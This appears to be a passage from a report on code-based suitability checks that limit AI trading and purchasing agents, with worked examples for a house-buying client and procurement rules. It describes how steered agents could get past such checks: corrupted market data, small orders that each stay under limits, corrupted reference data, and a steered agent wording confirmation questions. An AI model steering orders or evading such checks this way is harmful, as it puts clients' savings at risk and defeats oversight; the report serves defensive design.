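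- **Volatility.** The portfolio's yearly volatility must stay under a cap. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, used caps of 6% for conservative clients, 10% for moderate ones and 14% for aggressive ones.
- **Largest tolerable loss.** The client confirms a floor, F, below which her account must not fall. The program multiplies the amount in each holding, hᵢ, by the fraction it might lose in a bad market, sᵢ, and requires that Σhᵢsᵢ ≤ V − F, where V is the account's current value. Losses she has already suffered therefore reduce the risk the agent may take next.
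- **Concentration.** No single company may exceed a set share of the account. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, gives 10% as an example.
- **Liquidity.** The client must be able to sell most of the account within a week without a penalty.
- **Time horizon.** No bond or deposit may end after the date when she needs the money.
- **Profile changes.** A new goal, date, floor or risk tolerance takes effect only after she confirms it through a channel that the agent does not control.

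The program has to do its own arithmetic. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 difficult cases with rules on cash, fees and order sizes. GPT-5.5 produced valid orders in 60% of runs and Opus in 53%. GPT-5.5 often split an order so that the client paid an extra fee, while Opus often gave no amounts at all. Explaining the rules in words hardly helped, but when ordinary code supplied the fee calculations, the rates rose to 100% and 99%.

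A language model can still take part in the check if it can only make trades less likely. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) describes a model that investigates each proposed trade and can cancel or flag it, but cannot suggest or reverse trades. If the price has moved by 10% or more in ten days, code cancels the trade whatever the model concluded.

Some orders should always get through. In *AllPath* (2026), a trading system passes every order through fixed code, but its limits on value never stop the agent from closing an options position, because a check that traps someone in a position is itself dangerous. Likewise, the suitability check should still allow sales that reduce risk when falling prices have already taken an account below its floor. Long-term savers would also need a minimum holding in shares, in case false bad news prompts the agent to sell.

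The check also has to cover every way an agent can place an order. Wang and Saxena found limits on order size in the code of Webull's agent server, but the parts that validate options orders never used those limits.

### A house purchase in three years

Suppose a cautious client has $60,000 and plans to buy a house in three years. She needs at least $54,000 for the deposit, so that is her floor. Her agent has put $6,000 in a broad share fund and $54,000 in government bonds that mature before the purchase. Assume the bonds hold their value, and the share fund has a volatility of 18% and would fall 30% in a bad market.

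An outsider then corrupts the agent's market data. The agent sells $18,000 of bonds to buy a fund of small technology companies, which its data lists at 4% volatility and a likely 5% fall in a bad market. The check's data supplier lists 25% volatility and a 45% fall. The table adds the two funds' volatilities, which assumes that the funds rise and fall together.

| Rule | Limit | Before the order | After, on the agent's data | After, on the check's data |
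|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 6% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| Loss in a bad market | $6,000 | $1,800 | $2,700 | $9,900 |
| Largest single company | 10% | Under 1% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Saleable within a week | At least 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonds ending after the purchase | None | None | None | None |

The check blocks the order because it breaks the first two limits. In a bad market, the order would have left her $3,900 short of the deposit. A check that relied on the agent's data would have approved it.

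### Small orders that add up

Slanted content could instead lead the agent to move $1,800 a month from bonds into the ordinary share fund. After seven months she has 31% in shares, up from 10%. Every order passes the check, because even after the last one her portfolio's volatility is 5.6% and a bad market would cost her $5,580. But that is about three times what she stood to lose before. If 10% in shares was right for her, the change costs her about 1.1% of her savings a year, or $660, by the loss formula used earlier.

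To catch this, the program has to store the portfolio she last confirmed. Suppose it requires her approval for any order that would move her share of equities more than five percentage points from the share in that portfolio. The first purchase brings her share to 13% and goes through. The second would bring it to 16%, so it needs her approval.

Portfolios also drift without any steering. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice let holdings grow or shrink with the market instead of rebalancing them. If this client's share fund rose by 25%, it would grow from 10% to about 12% of her account without any orders. The program should count that drift, since it adds the same risk as a purchase, but record it separately so that a reviewer can see how much the agent bought.

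Each confirmed portfolio also becomes the starting point for the next change. A client who agrees to five more percentage points every few months could still end up with 31% in shares, so the confirmation screen should show her original portfolio as well as the latest one.

### Willingness and capacity

If the same client called herself aggressive, a 14% volatility cap would allow her about 78% in shares. Her floor would still limit her to 33%, because she needs the deposit however much she enjoys risk, and the program applies the lower limit. Someone who changed "cautious" to "aggressive" in her profile would not raise her limit on shares, since the 6% cap already allowed about 33%. To raise it, they would have to change the floor or the purchase date, and she could easily spot an error in either.

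Models seem to give more weight to willingness. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) used 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings, debts, risk tolerance and time horizon varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict these allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed. The table gives the contribution of stated risk tolerance to the predicted share of equities.

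| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

Age and time horizon mattered less, and income hardly at all. Searching the web made portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

These figures do not prove that the advice was wrong. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, and risk aversion is also central to the standard portfolio formula. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each detail. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports a more balanced pattern in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with time horizon and risk tolerance both among the main influences. Each model chose among portfolios with 30%, 60%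 or 90% in shares for 1,000 fictional clients, five times per client. Newer or larger models may therefore give more weight to a client's deadline. But a model that does so on average can still place a single order that puts her deposit at risk, which the floor is meant to prevent.

### When a client gives a different answer

A confirmed profile is only as reliable as the client's answers, and people often answer the same question differently when asked again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Of 3,712 respondents, 41% chose a different one of the four answers in 2009.

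The researchers then described 800 of these households to seven recent models, once with each answer, keeping all other facts the same. Depending on the model, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all households, and by 24 to 35 points among those whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people had probably changed their minds for good reason, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But the advice moved by a similar 11 to 18 points when the models received the answers of 171 people in Basel and Berlin, who had rated their willingness to take risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

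This noise would cause many false alarms. The recommended share of stocks moved by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of the households. If 10,000 similar clients answered the question again after two years, an alarm set at 20 points would go off for 2,300 to 3,500 of them, even with no attacker involved.

Warning the model that the answer is unreliable made most models' advice more stable, but it also led models to override some clients' stated preferences. With the warning, they advised people who had refused all financial risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Asking the client worked much better. In a test with 200 of the households, Bakshi and colleagues moved the current answer one level away from the previous one, and the advice shifted by 33.5 points on average. The shift fell to 1.9 points when the model first asked about the difference and the client said she had picked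 the wrong answer. When she said the change was deliberate, the models followed it at least as strongly as before.

The researchers scripted those replies, and real clients will often be less clear. The result still supports delaying a profile change until the client has answered a question about it. The broker should write that question, because a steered agent could word it to get the answer it expects. Several questions would also be better than one. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that averaging three equally good questions would raise the reliability of the answer from 0.47 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means no random error, though they did not test this.

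### Telling steering from ordinary bias

The check stops unsuitable orders whatever caused them, so a blocked order does not show that anyone attacked the agent. The model's own biases can also lead to unsuitable orders. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) found that ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini recommended riskier portfolios than a global index fund. About 93% of the money went into American shares, compared with 59% in the fund, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025). *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models strongly favoured a few products, particularly Apple and Microsoft shares. One model, Qwen-Plus, put almost 32% of its recommended stock investments into Apple. Prompts meant to reduce the bias barely helped.

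Those models are old, and more recent results are mixed. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison in which nine models and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers, but some newer ones took more risk. The most cautious model would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average adviser before fees. A check with only upper limits would not detect that shortfall.

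A broker therefore needs to know how each model behaves when nobody is steering it. The broker could run the agent on a fixed set of client profiles, with trusted data and no outside text, and record which limits its orders break and which products it chooses most often. A sudden rise in blocked orders for one little-known fund would then suggest steering. A campaign to promote Apple would be much harder to detect if the model already chooses Apple often.

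### False alarms and repaired orders

Kukreja and colleagues tested a working version of such a check. Three models divided money among 16 funds while the prompt nudged them towards investments such as technology or gold. Depending on the model and prompting method, 48% to 86% of the draft portfolios broke at least one limit. Every prompt contained a nudge, so the experiment can't show how many of these breaches the nudges caused.

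Every draft for a conservative client failed, and some of the failures were probably false alarms. The rules allowed at most 25% in any one fund, so a portfolio with 60% in a broad American bond fund broke the limit, even though such a fund holds thousands of bonds. A check that counted the companies and borrowers inside each fund would avoid this mistake.

When a draft failed, the program replaced it with the nearest portfolio that met all the limits, and no breaches remained. This works well for honest mistakes but lets steering partly succeed, because the nearest permitted portfolio is usually at the edge of the permitted range. If an attacker got the house buyer's agent to ask for 80% in shares, a repair would give her about 33%, while blocking the order would leave her at 10%.

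### Corrupted reference data

Someone who corrupts both the agent's data and the check's data can defeat the check. The program can make this harder by referring any product that it has no record of or whose risk figures suddenly improve, because a fund's true volatility over several years rarely halves overnight. However, clients would then have to wait for some legitimate new products.

Turning a client's wishes into rules can also introduce errors. *Agentic Trading* warns that using a language model for this step makes a supposedly predictable check less predictable. The client should therefore confirm the numbers, such as $54,000 and the purchase date, and not just a description of herself as cautious.

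Even with correct data, broad limits let a seller get his fund chosen over a similar one. A cap on fees helps, such as the 0.20% a year that Kukreja and colleagues used for conservative clients. But the check cannot show which of two cheap, suitable funds the agent would have chosen without the seller's influence.

### Clients who want more risk

A client may want more risk than the check allows, and it is her money. If she decides to buy a cheaper house or wait another five years, she can confirm a lower floor or a later date, and the limits will change to match. A day's delay before the new limits take effect would give her time to reconsider a decision she made after reading an exciting story.

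She might also want to gamble a small amount without putting her plans at risk. The broker could let her put $3,000 into a separate account without suitability limits and subtract that amount from the maximum loss allowed in the main account. Even if she lost all $3,000, she could still pay the deposit. This works only if the agent cannot move more money between the accounts.

### A proposal for procurement

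Companies that use purchasing agents have no equivalent of suitability to build on. The two rules below are untested proposals.

The first rule compares total costs. The company's finance department fixes the discount rate, d, and the number of years it expects to use the machine. Ordinary software then calculates, for each machine that meets the specification:

Total cost = price + the sum of each year's running cost ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ, where t is the year

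If the agent's choice costs over 5% more than the cheapest option on this measure, the software refers the purchase to a person. Suppose the two machines in the earlier example cost $20,000 and $26,000, and the agent picks the $20,000 one, which costs $1,200 a year more to run for ten years. At a discount rate of 4%, the extra running costs add about $9,730, which makes it 14% more expensive overall than the other machine, so the software refers the purchase. At a rate of 13%, it is only 2% more expensive, and the purchase goes through.

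The second rule uses the payback period, which is the extra price divided by the yearly saving. Here it is $6,000 ÷ $1,200, or five years. If the company wants to consider any extra spending that pays for itself within six years, the agent must refer the decision before rejecting the better machine. Payback is a cruder measure because it ignores the time value of money and any savings after the extra price is recovered. But it does not use the discount rate, so it still works if someone has altered that rate.

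Both rules need running costs from a source other than the seller's page, such as independent tests or the company's own meters. If a new machine has no such record, the software could calculate the annual saving below which the cheaper machine is the better buy, about $740 at a 4% discount rate, and ask an engineer whether the saving could plausibly be that small. It should also require several quotes, since a comparison is of little use if the agent found only one supplier.

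Comparing total costs might also reduce a model's preference for established brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly favoured these brands when products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared when quality differed. Where total costs are equal, the rules would still let the agent pick the established brand every time. The buyer would lose little, but an equally good new supplier might never make a sale.
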